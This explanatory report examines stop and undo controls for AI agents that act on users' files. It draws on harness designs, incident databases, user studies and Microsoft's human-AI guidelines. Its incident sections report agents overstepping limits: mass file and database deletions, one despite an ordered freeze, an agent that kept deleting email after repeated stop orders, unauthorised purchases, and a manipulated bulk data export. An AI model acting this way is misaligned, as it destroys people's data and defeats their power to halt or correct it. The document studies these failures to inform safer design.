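# Global stop and undo controls for AI agents that act on users' files

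## What can an AI agent do to a person's files, and what do "stop" and "undo" mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on files, programs or services. A chatbot asked about a messy folder replies with advice, but an agent with access to that folder can create subfolders and open, move, rename, overwrite or delete files. Companies now sell such agents to people who have never programmed. The AI company Anthropic offers one for office work, and its help page, *Get started with Claude Cowork*, includes the sample request "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date", which can involve hundreds of files.

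People who hand over a job like that often want one control that stops the agent and another that reverses what it did. In a word processor, a single program holds the document, so that program can handle both "cancel" and "undo". An agent's work passes through several pieces of software, some possibly on a different computer, and the effect of either control depends on how many of those pieces it reaches.

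### From a request to a changed file

Suppose a user types "tidy this folder". The message goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the AI model that passes on messages, runs the model's tool calls and can refuse or end them. A tool call is one request by the model to act, such as moving a file or running a command. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools, and the model replies with a tool call, perhaps to list the folder's contents. The harness runs the call and returns the file names. The model then sends a call to create a subfolder for invoices, and another to move a PDF into it. The model uses each result to choose its next step, until it replies in plain text with no tool call.

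UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* divide an agent's action into three layers. The model chooses the next step, the harness checks it against policy and routes it, and the operating system or a remote service carries it out. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, though the slides note that people often mistakenly think the model executes tools directly.

The harness is therefore a natural place for both controls. If it doesn't run the next move, the PDF stays where it is, whatever the model has requested. The harness also handles each request before the file changes, so it can save the old version first. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, does both. It runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands, where pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Before each edit with its file tools, Claude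 Code also takes a snapshot, a saved copy of files as they are at one moment. The operating system could also provide either control, by ending a process or keeping backups.

The model is a poor place for a stop control. It can stop requesting tool calls, but the user must first get a message to it. In Claude Code, a message typed while tool calls are running reaches the model only when those calls finish.

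*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the same cycle in more detail for OpenDev, an open-source agent. At the start of each round, the harness collects any new messages from the user, shortens the conversation if it has grown too long, and then calls the model. Up to five tool calls that only read can run in parallel, while calls that write run one after another. The harness checks for an interrupt at six points in each round, including just before the model acts and while tools run, and it keeps a log of file changes for rollback. Because writes run in sequence, interrupting a single agent during a tidy-up should leave some files in their new places and the rest untouched, with at most one move unfinished. Several agents working at once could leave more moves unfinished.

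In Claude Cowork, the agent runs on Anthropic's servers and reaches the user's folders through a desktop app. If the user quits the app, the session loses access to those folders but keeps running, and closing the laptop doesn't stop it either.

How much an agent can change depends on its tools. File tools let it read and edit files. A shell, which runs typed commands, lets it do nearly everything else. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Some agents can also control the mouse and keyboard, which Anthropic calls computer use. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that computer use lets Claude open, change or delete files outside the folders the user has connected, through any app the user has approved.

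### Controls before, during and after an action

The controls that people loosely group under "stop" and "undo" act at different times:

| When it acts | Control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Limit | Rules out certain actions in advance, such as writing outside one folder |
| Before an action | Approval prompt | Puts a question to the user before an action runs |
| During the work | Pause | Holds the work so that the user can resume it |
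| During the work | Takeover | Lets the user do part of the work by hand, then return control to the agent |
| During the work | Stop | Ends the agent's work, including steps waiting to run |
| After an action | Undo | Puts files back into the state they had before one or more agent actions |
| After an action | Compensation | Offsets, by a new action, an effect that nobody can undo |

A limit can work by withholding a tool. OpenDev's planning helper, which explores a project and drafts a plan, receives only tools that read, so it cannot request a write. An approval prompt leaves the action possible but asks the user first. Cowork requires the user to select "Allow" before it permanently deletes files, and Claude Code in its manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. This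 counts as a limit because the classifier blocks them without asking the user.

Takeover is familiar from agents that operate a screen. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two of them, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Manus has a "Take Over" function that lets the user operate the agent's computer directly and then return control. Operator lets the user step in where the task requires it, for instance to log in. When an agent is tidying files, the user could take over to file a few ambiguous scans and then let the agent continue with the rest, whereas a pause alone would leave those scans unfiled.

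Pause and stop can be hard to tell apart in real products. When a user presses Esc in Claude Code, the running tool call ends and Claude waits for the next instruction. The conversation is kept, so one more message can restart the same job. If the user has already queued messages, Claude Code sends those next, so work can resume immediately after a key press that many people would take for a full stop.

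Stopping an agent, even completely, does not undo what it has already done. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a reference to Claude Code's keyboard shortcuts, says in its entry for Esc that Claude "keeps the work done so far". If an agent is sorting family photos by camera model and the owner, who wanted them sorted by year, stops it partway through, the photos it has already moved stay in the camera folders and the rest stay where they were. The collection is then split between two schemes, which may well be more annoying than either scheme alone.

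Undo has the opposite weakness, since it comes too late to prevent anything. Suppose an agent renames a budget spreadsheet at 9 a.m. At 10, a program looks for the spreadsheet under its old name, finds nothing, and emails out a report with empty columns. If the user undoes the renaming at noon, the spreadsheet gets its old name back, but the recipients still have the faulty report. Undo also doesn't stop an agent that is still working. Its next tool call could rename the file again, so the user has to stop the agent first to be sure the undo lasts.

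The faulty report calls for compensation. A correction by email may repair most of the damage, but recipients now have two messages and may have acted on the faulty one. Snapshots don't help here, because Claude Code's cover only file changes, and Anthropic states that actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployments, "can't be checkpointed". Selective undo, a more precise form of reversal, reverses chosen actions while keeping later ones. It would let the photo owner undo the camera folders and keep the invoices that the agent correctly filed afterward.

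### What makes a control global

The one window a user sees, with its one stop button, is often only part of the agent, though the user can reasonably take it for the whole. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a single typed request to fix a small bug and run the relevant checks starts six separate shell processes. A large job may also involve helper agents, which take on parts of the task, and scheduled tasks, which start later without anyone present.

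Here, a global stop reaches every step, program, helper agent and scheduled task that belongs to the work, whether or not it is on the screen. A global undo covers the file changes any of them made. Guideline 17 of the human-AI interaction guidelines by Amershi and colleagues uses "global controls" differently, for settings that govern what an AI system monitors and how it behaves.

Programs are the simplest case, but even they can keep running after the visible task ends. Claude Code can leave a command running in the background while it answers new messages. According to a newer edition of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a command that reaches its time limit normally moves to the background instead of stopping. To handle interrupts, OpenDev starts each command in a process group, so one signal from the harness ends the command and any programs it has launched.

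Helper agents complicate both stop and undo. In the older edition of Anthropic's shortcut reference, killing background helpers requires a separate key combination, pressed twice within three seconds. Anthropic also warns that rewinding a Claude Code session does not undo most edits by helper agents, and recommends the version-control program Git for reverting them. In Bui's OpenDev, by contrast, a helper receives only three shared services from the main program, including the managers for approval and undo. Developers have therefore built an undo shared across helpers, though one cannot judge from a design description how reliably it works.

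Scheduled work is the easiest to forget. Claude Code users can have a prompt repeat at intervals. According to Anthropic, if a user leaves a background session with Ctrl+C while a self-paced loop is waiting for its next round, that round still starts on schedule unless the user pressed Esc before leaving. These loops expire after seven days. Other scheduled tasks don't depend on a session. Cowork's run in the cloud even when all the user's devices are off. Local tasks in Anthropic's desktop app have direct access to the user's files, but they start only when the app is open and the computer is awake.

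Finding all this activity is a large part of the difficulty. Claude Code's background sessions keep running with no terminal attached, and Anthropic provides a single screen that lists them by state (working, waiting for input or finished). Such a list shows the user what a global stop would have to reach, but it does not itself stop anything.

### Direct manipulation and the recycle bin

Most people learned to handle files very differently, through direct manipulation, a style of interface in which they act on visible objects and immediately see the result of each small, reversible action. The standard example is the file manager, such as File Explorer on Windows or Finder on a Mac, which shows files and folders as icons. A user can drag a letter into a folder, see it move, and drag it back. Deletion works the same way. When a user sends a file to the recycle bin, Windows moves it to a hidden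 folder and records its original name and location so that a "restore" command can return it.

Shome and colleagues call direct manipulation the long-dominant approach for graphical interfaces and contrast it with agents that issue commands on the user's behalf. They trace the disagreement over the two approaches to a debate between Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, long before today's language models. With an agent, the user may see only that a folder has changed, without seeing the objects or the separate actions.

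The recycle bin also offers limited protection. It is a feature of the desktop software, and a program has to send deleted files there explicitly. Microsoft's *SHFileOperationW function (shellapi.h)* documents an older Windows function for copying, moving and deleting files. The function deletes files permanently unless the program sets a flag that sends them to the Recycle Bin. Typed commands generally skip the bin. Microsoft's *del* warns that once the Windows command "del" deletes a file, "you can't retrieve it". The Mac and Linux equivalent, "rm", removes the file's entry from its folder without moving anything to the trash. The data may remain on the disk until something overwrites it, but ordinary programs can no longer open it.

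What happens to a deleted file also depends on where it was stored. A file that a user deletes from the hard disk goes to the bin, but Microsoft's *Delete a file* states that one deleted from a network location "is destroyed".

An agent with a shell on the user's own machine can run these same commands. If Claude Code deletes old downloads with "rm", the files never enter the trash, and rewinding the session will not restore them because Claude Code's snapshots exclude files changed by shell commands. A move command can also cause a loss, since moving a file to a name already in use can replace the older file without sending it to the trash.

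The harness has the text of the command before it runs, so a limit or an approval prompt can still catch what the bin and the snapshots would miss. Cowork's deletion prompt is one such safeguard, but Anthropic cautions that it does not cover computer use. During computer use, the agent may well delete a file as a person would, by clicking in the file manager, and a file deleted from the hard disk that way would ordinarily go to the bin.

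## Why do users ask for ways to halt or reverse an agent?

Some people who want these controls have lost files to an agent, and many more have read about someone who did. In February 2026, a user asked Claude Cowork to clean up their wife's desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing, and the problem became apparent only when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared, so a stop button would have done little to help. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) includes the case in a large collection of agent failures but does not record whether anyone still had a copy of the photographs.

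Two months earlier, another user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear the cache of a single project. A cache holds temporary files that a program can rebuild, so deleting one is normally harmless. The agent instead ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition, a section of the disk that Windows shows as a separate drive. The command bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues do not mention a backup.

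The most detailed account of a file loss comes from September 2026, when a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the incident most fully. The developer was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-option data, and had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders, and these pointed to the developer's working files. During the cleanup, Claude Code treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted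 the files they pointed to.

The agent deleted about 55,550 files, at more than 500 a second, when the developer had wanted only about 7,300 of them gone. If the pace was even, a developer who noticed the mistake and pressed stop within five seconds would still have lost over 2,000 working files. The agent's message asking the developer to stop and read came after the deletion had finished.

Only a surviving copy could have restored the files, and there seems to have been none. The project had a version history in Git, but its stored contents were on the same computer and disappeared along with the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files themselves. Commenters on Reddit criticized the lack of a remote backup, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The story comes from one Reddit post,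 which is no longer online. InternetUA and SC Media UK both took it from TechRadar, so the three reports amount to a single unconfirmed account.

Other losses also began with routine work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude wiped a user's home directory, the folder that holds their personal files, during a test of protections against deletion. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. If an agent's own repairs can make a loss worse, users have good reason to want an undo that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

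In two well-known cases, agents deleted live databases that the owners later recovered. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells AI programming tools, deleted the database of a company founder who had ordered a freeze on all changes. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, working on a routine task for the company PocketOS, deleted the company's database and its attached backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed deletion. Before the recovery, both owners had heard or assumed that their data was gone. An undo control that showed which copies still existed might have spared them some of the alarm.

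### Patterns in 695 incidents

Single cases show what can happen, but the press tends to pick the spectacular ones. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched by product name, tag and words in titles, and found 979 records. After removing 29 duplicates, they checked the other 950 against the original news reports and dropped 255, for instance because the system was not an agent or no harm had occurred, which left 695 records.

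They grouped the breakdowns into 12 failure modes, working upward from the incidents. Some modes have little to do with stopping or undoing, such as users not realizing that they are dealing with an AI. The researchers also coded each incident for autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the user only delegates, approves or observes. By this measure 453 incidents had low autonomy and 242 had high autonomy. Five of the modes bear directly on the two controls:

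| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | Users can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
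| Intervention or handoff failure | Users try to stop or override the agent, or to hand over to a person, and do not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

An incident can fall under several modes, so adding up the rows would count some incidents more than once.

Of the 60 incidents in which people had no real chance to step in, 54 involved high autonomy. An agent that carries out a chain of actions by itself can finish the damaging one before the user can respond, as happened at PocketOS. In another case, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The export required no approval and was logged only after the data had left.

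Users have tried to stop AI systems and failed. Some chatbot users objected to no effect, and a Meta director repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her email, but it continued. Wang and colleagues found that when people did regain control, they generally did so from outside the conversation. One German man's Alexa speaker started playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music stopped only when police entered the apartment and unplugged the speaker.

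Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to users typing instructions and prohibitions into the same chat, where a prohibition is only one of the inputs that affect what the model does. The freeze at Replit was such a prohibition, and nothing outside the model enforced it. This is probably the best argument in the incident record for a separate stop control that acts on the harness rather than just adding another message. The argument is still an interpretation of news reports, since the researchers did not test any controls.

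Repair, by contrast, fails when the action doesn't leave behind what the reversal needs, such as a file in the recycle bin or a backup on another disk. Sometimes the reversal needs something other than data. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, and when someone asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place.

The same model can pose very different risks to its user depending on what the company or the user allows it to do. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang and colleagues argue that it would have returned a list if it had only had permission to report. They classify such cases as "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user believed they had delegated. This mode has the most incidents of the 12, at 261.

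These counts do not show how often such failures happen, because the collections do not include a total to divide by, such as the number of tasks people gave to agents. The counts also depend on publicity. Wang and colleagues warn that severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism may be overrepresented. If someone loses a folder, restores it from a backup and tells nobody, the incident is not counted. The search missed some cases too. The researchers checked a sample of 280 records it had left out and found that 23 qualified. If that sample is typical, the 2,775 records left out contain roughly 230 more incidents.

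The incidents also span 2016 to 2026 and include smart speakers, companion chatbots and driver-assistance systems, so not all of the 81 cases of insufficient control involve an agent acting on someone's files. Most high-autonomy incidents come from the later years, when the products were more capable and journalists may have had different interests. For these reasons, the researchers draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. Neither collection has a field for whether anyone could undo the outcome, which is what someone deciding about backups would most want to know.

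### Fear of losing something

Users who were asked or observed directly in four studies had several distinct reasons for wanting more control over an agent. Incident collections are a poor guide to what people want in ordinary use because they are built from cases of harm.

The most obvious reason is fear of loss. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. It drew on 221 Reddit posts about unwanted results, selected from 1,850, and interviews with 14 people who had used such agents. One Reddit user feared that an agent might "get mad or hallucinate" and run a command that deletes everything on the computer. Another worried that an agent could delete files if it wanted to. As far as the paper reports, neither had lost anything.

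One interviewee lost all the footage from a long screen recording when an agent clicked the wrong thing and stopped it. A prompt before file deletion would not have prevented the loss, because the agent never deleted a file. A snapshot might not have helped either, if none of the recording had been saved to disk yet.

The study cannot show how common such fears are. Its search terms included "mistake" and "fault", which favor complaints, and 14 interviews are too few for an estimate.

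Developers have seen smaller losses first-hand. In early 2025, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft employees use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in software projects they had already contributed to (*Sharp Tools*, 2025). While one developer was reading a test log, the agent ran new, unrequested tests, and the log disappeared. Another developer abandoned an issue after the agent ran a long series of commands and corrupted the software environment.

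Kumar and colleagues note that Cursor showed each code edit as a proposal that the developer could reject, but a terminal command could change the project permanently. The agent ran commands after 10% of the prompts that had not asked for any. An undo that covers only edits would therefore not reverse the kind of action that made these two developers lose their work.

### Losing sight of the work

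The developers stopped the agent far more often when it took many actions in one response. They cut off 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as edits or commands, and 9% of responses with three or fewer. One developer was uncomfortable when they couldn't "track exactly what and where" the agent was editing. Another, who failed to finish the task, complained that the agent "took over" and left a mess.

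The 39% rests on very few cases. Across all 269 prompts, the developers stopped the agent 11% of the time, which is possible only if long responses were rare. Assuming one response per prompt, the percentages imply about 18 long responses, of which developers stopped about seven. Kumar and colleagues also report that developers stopped 61% of responses with terminal commands and 21% of those without. Both figures are well above the overall 11%, so they must describe a different set of responses or contain an error. It is plausible that developers stop long responses more often, but I doubt the difference is as large as reported.

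The developers also rarely stopped the agent. They watched it live during 84% of prompts, but usually let it finish and then asked it to correct its work. Cursor let them return the conversation to an earlier point, and the researchers had demonstrated this beforehand, yet developers used it on only 15% of the problems. One developer saw the agent doing something "no longer helpful" and was scared that it would break something, but decided to wait until it had finished. Waiting makes sense if people don't know what state an interrupted agent will leave behind. Most of the developers were new to the tool, and the researchers had asked them to use the AI for everything they could, so they might have given up on it sooner in their daily work.

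Novices can lose track of what an agent is doing even when they can watch it live. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 31 people who had never used an agent each did two tasks with Manus or Operator, such as planning a holiday, making slides or deciding how to spend $2,000. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error. Operator generally froze then without showing an error message, and many users did not realize that anything had gone wrong. Some participants also hesitated to message Manus while it was working, in case it lost its progress.

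One participant said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." Another wanted a stop button. Both liked the agents. The first called the output "very comprehensive and thorough", and the second thought it was "worth it in every sense of the word". The tasks did not involve tidying or deleting the participants' own files, so fear of deletion is unlikely to explain these requests. A pause would have given people time to look at what the agent was doing.

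Direct requests for undo are harder to find in these studies, but people describe trouble getting back to a good version. One participant asked the agent to remove some text from a slide and felt that this took longer than creating the other seven slides. Several thought it would be faster to start again than to have the agent fix its own work. A developer in *Sharp Tools* advised going back to an earlier point rather than repeatedly correcting a confused agent, and one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted to correct an agent midway without restarting the whole task. Shome and colleagues recommend rollback, checkpoints and selective reversal in response, but did not build or test them.

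### Keeping the final say

The participant who asked for a stop button wanted more say over how long the agent worked on each prompt. Users can want this kind of control even when nothing has gone wrong. Another participant in the same study complained that the agent had planned a trip without asking about beds or the view from the room.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) uses the term "delegation regret" for cases where an agent does the job acceptably but the user regrets that it acted beyond what they would have authorized. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech carried out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and can handle files, commands and messages. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

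The 20 students trusted OpenClaw least with emailing a professor. Their average trust was 3.10 for that task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 objected that OpenClaw had sent the message without a confirmation step. One acknowledged having told it to send the email but still thought a person should review the text first.

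High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. In one task, the agent identified the final version of an assignment for submission, and the student still decided what to do with the file. The students rated their wish for approval at only 2.40 for this task, although a mistake could have lowered their grade.

In a smaller episode, closer to everyday file work, OpenClaw drew up a two-day schedule and saved it as a file in the student's folder, which surprised eight of the 20 students. The schedule was useful and the extra file was easy to delete, but one student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned saving it. Undo can remove such a file, but the agent will still have acted without telling anyone.

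Fifteen students asked for better previews, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. Both apply before the agent acts, so the study is better evidence for asking users first than for stop or undo controls.

The study also has weaknesses. The email task got the lowest rating for success, 3.70, while every other task scored at least 4.30, so part of the lost trust may reflect a poorer result. This version of OpenClaw also sent email without showing a draft, so an agent with a simple preview might have caused much less regret. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge as limits that all the students did the tasks in the same order and used only one agent.

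### Users who want fewer interruptions

Some people would rather hear less from an agent. In the study by Shome and colleagues, at least three participants preferred to see only the final output, while at least three others wanted progress updates. One who preferred only the final output found the running commentary "almost an overwhelming amount of information". People told Zhang and colleagues that slow operation and constant requests for confirmation made them feel they might as well do the task themselves.

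The same person can want to approve some of an agent's actions but not others. Pochampally and colleagues describe students who wanted no interruption while the agent searched files but required a confirmation before it sent an email. But the students' average rating for wanting approval during the file search was 2.85, close to the middle of the scale, so some probably did want the agent to ask even then.

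Some users complain about prompts and progress reports, which take up attention whether or not anything is wrong. Users can ignore a stop button or an undo history until they need it. People who look only at the finished result may depend on undo the most, because they will find a mistake after the agent has made it. One participant who felt overwhelmed by an agent's commentary later watched an agent go in circles on a task it lacked the access to complete, and regretted not stepping in to troubleshoot.

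## What do Amershi and colleagues recommend, and is their "global control" a stop button?

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), one of the main sets of guidelines for AI products, includes a guideline called "Provide global controls". It covers standing settings, such as whether a photo app may use the user's location history. Guideline 9, on correcting the AI, covers undo, and guideline 8, on dismissing the AI, is the closest to a stop button. None of the 18 guidelines mentions halting work that an AI has already begun.

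### From 168 recommendations to 18

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, wanted to bring together about 20 years of scattered advice. They collected 168 candidate recommendations from research papers, public articles and company guidelines. Three team members grouped these into 35 concepts, then dropped those that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of AI, or not specific to AI. That left 20 draft guidelines.

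Eleven team members then tested the draft guidelines with a modified heuristic evaluation. Ordinarily, a few specialists inspect an interface against a short list of principles and note where it breaks them. The team wanted to test the list itself, so the evaluators spent an hour with AI features of their choice and looked for cases that followed a draft guideline as well as cases that broke it. They inspected 13 products or features. Afterward the team merged overlapping drafts, removed some that rarely applied, and split those that joined several ideas with "and". One draft on "invocation, correction, and dismissal" became guidelines 7, 8 and 9. The list now had 18 guidelines.

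At this stage, the evaluators found few examples of the draft guideline "informing the user when to take control", and the team folded it into guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt". Under guideline 10, an AI asks a question or does less when it is uncertain what the user wants. That helps only if the system detects its own uncertainty. If an agent misreads a folder and shows no sign of doubt, guideline 10 gives the user no way to step in. The shortage of examples may also reflect the products of the time more than what users needed.

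The largest test involved 49 people with at least a year's experience in human-computer interaction, whom the team recruited through mailing lists at a large software company. Each examined one AI feature in a product they already knew and looked for examples of all 18 guidelines. After the researchers had removed duplicates and sorted out misunderstandings, 785 examples remained:

| Participants' judgment | Examples |
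|---|---|
| The product follows the guideline | 313 |
| The product violates the guideline | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| The guideline does not apply | 106 |

The team reworded nine guidelines in response. Eleven experts from the same company then compared the old and new wording and preferred the new for eight of the nine.

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared Microsoft's set with guidelines that Google and Apple published in the same year as Microsoft. Only Microsoft's set came with an explicit account of how its authors had developed and evaluated it.

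In the evaluation, specialists could find the guidelines at work in real products and mostly tell them apart. Nobody compared users of one design with users of another, so the evaluation doesn't show whether people do better with products that follow the guidelines. In their summary, Amershi and colleagues state that participants found every guideline in every product category, but they also report no examples of guideline 10 for social networks or of guideline 14, on cautious updates, for activity trackers.

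### Products that suggested, sorted and counted

Participants examined the 20 products, two from each of ten categories: shopping recommendations, route planning, music recommendations, step counting, autocomplete, social network feed filtering, email sorting by importance, spoken reminders, suggested photo albums and web search. None of the products was an agent with free access to files.

The email and photo products came closest to acting on users' files. The email services sorted messages without asking, but a message in the wrong tab still exists, and the user can move it back. The photo organizers only suggested albums. Most of the other features finish almost at once, so when someone sees a poor song recommendation, there is nothing left to stop. Participants therefore had little reason to notice that a stop button was missing.

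Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines might not suit every kind of AI system, and that high-risk areas such as robot-assisted surgery may need guidelines of their own. In *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, the Microsoft post that announced the work, they add that more capable AI may require further guidelines.

The guidelines are also limited because the team deliberately chose ones that someone can check by inspecting the interface. An inspector can see whether a file agent has a stop button, but not whether the button ends a command running in the background or cancels a task scheduled for tomorrow.

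### The five guidelines closest to stop and undo

Amershi and colleagues group the guidelines by when they are likely to matter: initially, during interaction, when the AI is wrong, and over time. Wang and colleagues reuse these stages in their 2026 taxonomy of agent failures. Guidelines 7, 8 and 9 belong to "when wrong", and guidelines 16 and 17 belong to "over time". The examples below come from the 49 participants.

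| Guideline | What it recommends | A product that follows it | A product that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Support efficient invocation | Users can easily call on the AI when they need it | A voice assistant starts when the user says its wake phrase | A navigation app remembers where the user parked a car, but offers no easy way to have it remember a bicycle |
| 8. Support efficient dismissal | Users can easily dismiss or ignore AI services they don't want | A user who has woken a voice assistant can say "never mind" | An activity tracker does not make clear how to turn off background step tracking |
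| 9. Support efficient correction | Users can easily edit, refine or recover when the AI is wrong | A search engine corrects a query's spelling but offers one click back to the original | An activity tracker does not let users edit the number of steps |
| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Users learn at once how their actions will affect the AI's later behavior | A music service responds to a tap on "like" with a notice that similar recommendations will follow | A social network leaves unclear what unfollowing someone will change |
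| 17. Provide global controls | Users can set what the AI monitors and how it behaves across the whole system | A photo organizer lets users turn on location history so that it can group photos by place | An email service offers only an on/off switch for its sorting feature |

Guideline 7 is the least relevant to stopping an AI, because it is about starting one. It might still apply when a user wants a paused agent to resume.

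Guideline 16 is about how the user's own actions affect the AI's later behavior. It therefore covers pressing Stop, but not previews of an agent's work, such as telling the user that a tidy-up will move 312 files. To follow it, a file agent's interface would show what pressing Stop did and did not end, including any scheduled task that will still run tonight. After an undo, the interface would show whether the agent will avoid the same change next time or make it again.

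### How "coarse controls" became "global controls"

Guideline 17 began as "allow coarse controls". During their own evaluation, the team merged two other drafts into it: "enable users to change privacy permissions" and "allow private mode". Both concern what the AI may collect or use, which explains the word "monitors" in the final text.

The evaluators had trouble telling guideline 17 from guideline 9, which covers efficient correction. Several found a product that let them adjust a setting and recorded it under guideline 9. The team added the word "global" to distinguish a setting that applies everywhere from the correction of a single mistake.

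In the study with 49 participants, people still confused guideline 17 with guideline 15 six times. Guideline 15, then called "Encourage feedback", concerns reactions to individual results, such as marking one email as important. The team renamed it "Encourage granular feedback" and expanded the explanation of guideline 17, under which designers should now let people "globally customize what the AI system monitors and how it behaves". Ten of the 11 experts then agreed that the two guidelines differed in meaning, and nine found them easy to distinguish.

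If a file agent puts an invoice in the wrong folder and the user moves it back, that is a correction. Marking the agent's move as a mistake so that the agent can learn from it is granular feedback. A user's rule that no agent may ever open the tax folder is a global control.

Participants found some of the most evidence of relevance for Guideline 17, and it was among the guidelines that products violated much more often than they followed. People evidently expected settings that many products lacked. The result is not evidence of demand for stop buttons, because the complaints were about problems such as a music service with no apparent way to stop it from tracking listening data.

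### A narrow and a wide reading

On a narrow reading, guideline 17 (global controls) covers only standing settings, guideline 9 (correction) covers recovery, and no guideline covers halting work in progress. On a wide reading, a stop and an undo that reach all of an agent's activity would implement both of those guidelines and guideline 8 (dismissal).

The wording of guideline 17 supports the narrow reading, and so does its place under "over time". People use a stop button when something is going wrong, and the paper covers that situation in a separate stage. The paper's examples of guideline 17 are also all settings: location history, private search results and preferences for directions. One participant rated an email service as violating the guideline because it offered only an on/off switch.

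Microsoft has kept to this meaning in its later material for designers. *Provide global controls* (2021) explains the guideline as system-wide preferences, such as parental controls in a search engine. *Windows Copilot* (2024) applies it to an AI assistant, where one global control sets whether results come from work files or the web and another sets the conversation style, but neither would stop anything.

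The wide reading is better supported for guidelines 8 and 9. Microsoft's *Copilot in Word*, an example with screenshots from April 2024, presents a "Stop generating" button as efficient dismissal. Microsoft therefore counts halting work in progress as dismissal, although the 2019 text mentions only dismissing or ignoring unwanted services. The step-tracking example in the table also supports this reading, since the participant wanted to turn off something that was already running. But stopping a draft leaves only unfinished text, whereas stopping a file agent can leave a folder half-sorted. Guideline 8 also covers ignoring a service, but ignoring a file agent would let it continue.

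Undo is the best supported of these controls. Guideline 9 includes the word "recover", and the search engine's one-click return to the original query is a small undo. In Microsoft's Pattern 9C, "Undo automated actions", the system tells the user that the AI has changed something, then provides a way to reverse it. Microsoft intends the pattern for an AI that alters the user's input without being asked, as autocorrect does. A file agent usually works on request and can change hundreds of items, so the pattern needs some adapting. Microsoft also warns that users may not know which of the AI's outputs a correction applies to, a problem that would be worse with files.

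The wide reading is weakest on guideline 17, where "global" describes a setting that applies to everything the AI does from now on. In "global undo", the word describes a reversal of everything the agent has already done. Amershi and colleagues added "global" to distinguish settings from corrections, so anyone who cites guideline 17 in support of an undo button is confusing the two again.

Guideline 17 can still support settings offered alongside a stop and an undo. A user might choose which folders agents may enter, whether the harness takes a snapshot before every job, and whether scheduled tasks may start when nobody is present. A switch that keeps all agents from starting new work would also count as a global control, if it was not the only setting. The guideline does not specify whether such a switch should also end work already running.

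A designer can cite guideline 9 to support an undo control and guideline 8 to support a stop control, though the case for the stop rests partly on Microsoft's later example. Neither guideline requires the control to reach every helper agent, background command and scheduled task, so a designer needs another source for that requirement. The omission is not advice against such controls, because Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a set of cards for design teams, explains that the guidelines are not rules and need not be used as a checklist. A guideline about halting a process would also have been in keeping with others of the time. Wright and colleagues quote one from Apple's 2019 set, "Let people cancel calibration at any time", where calibration means adjusting an AI model to a particular user.

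### "Termination" in 1999

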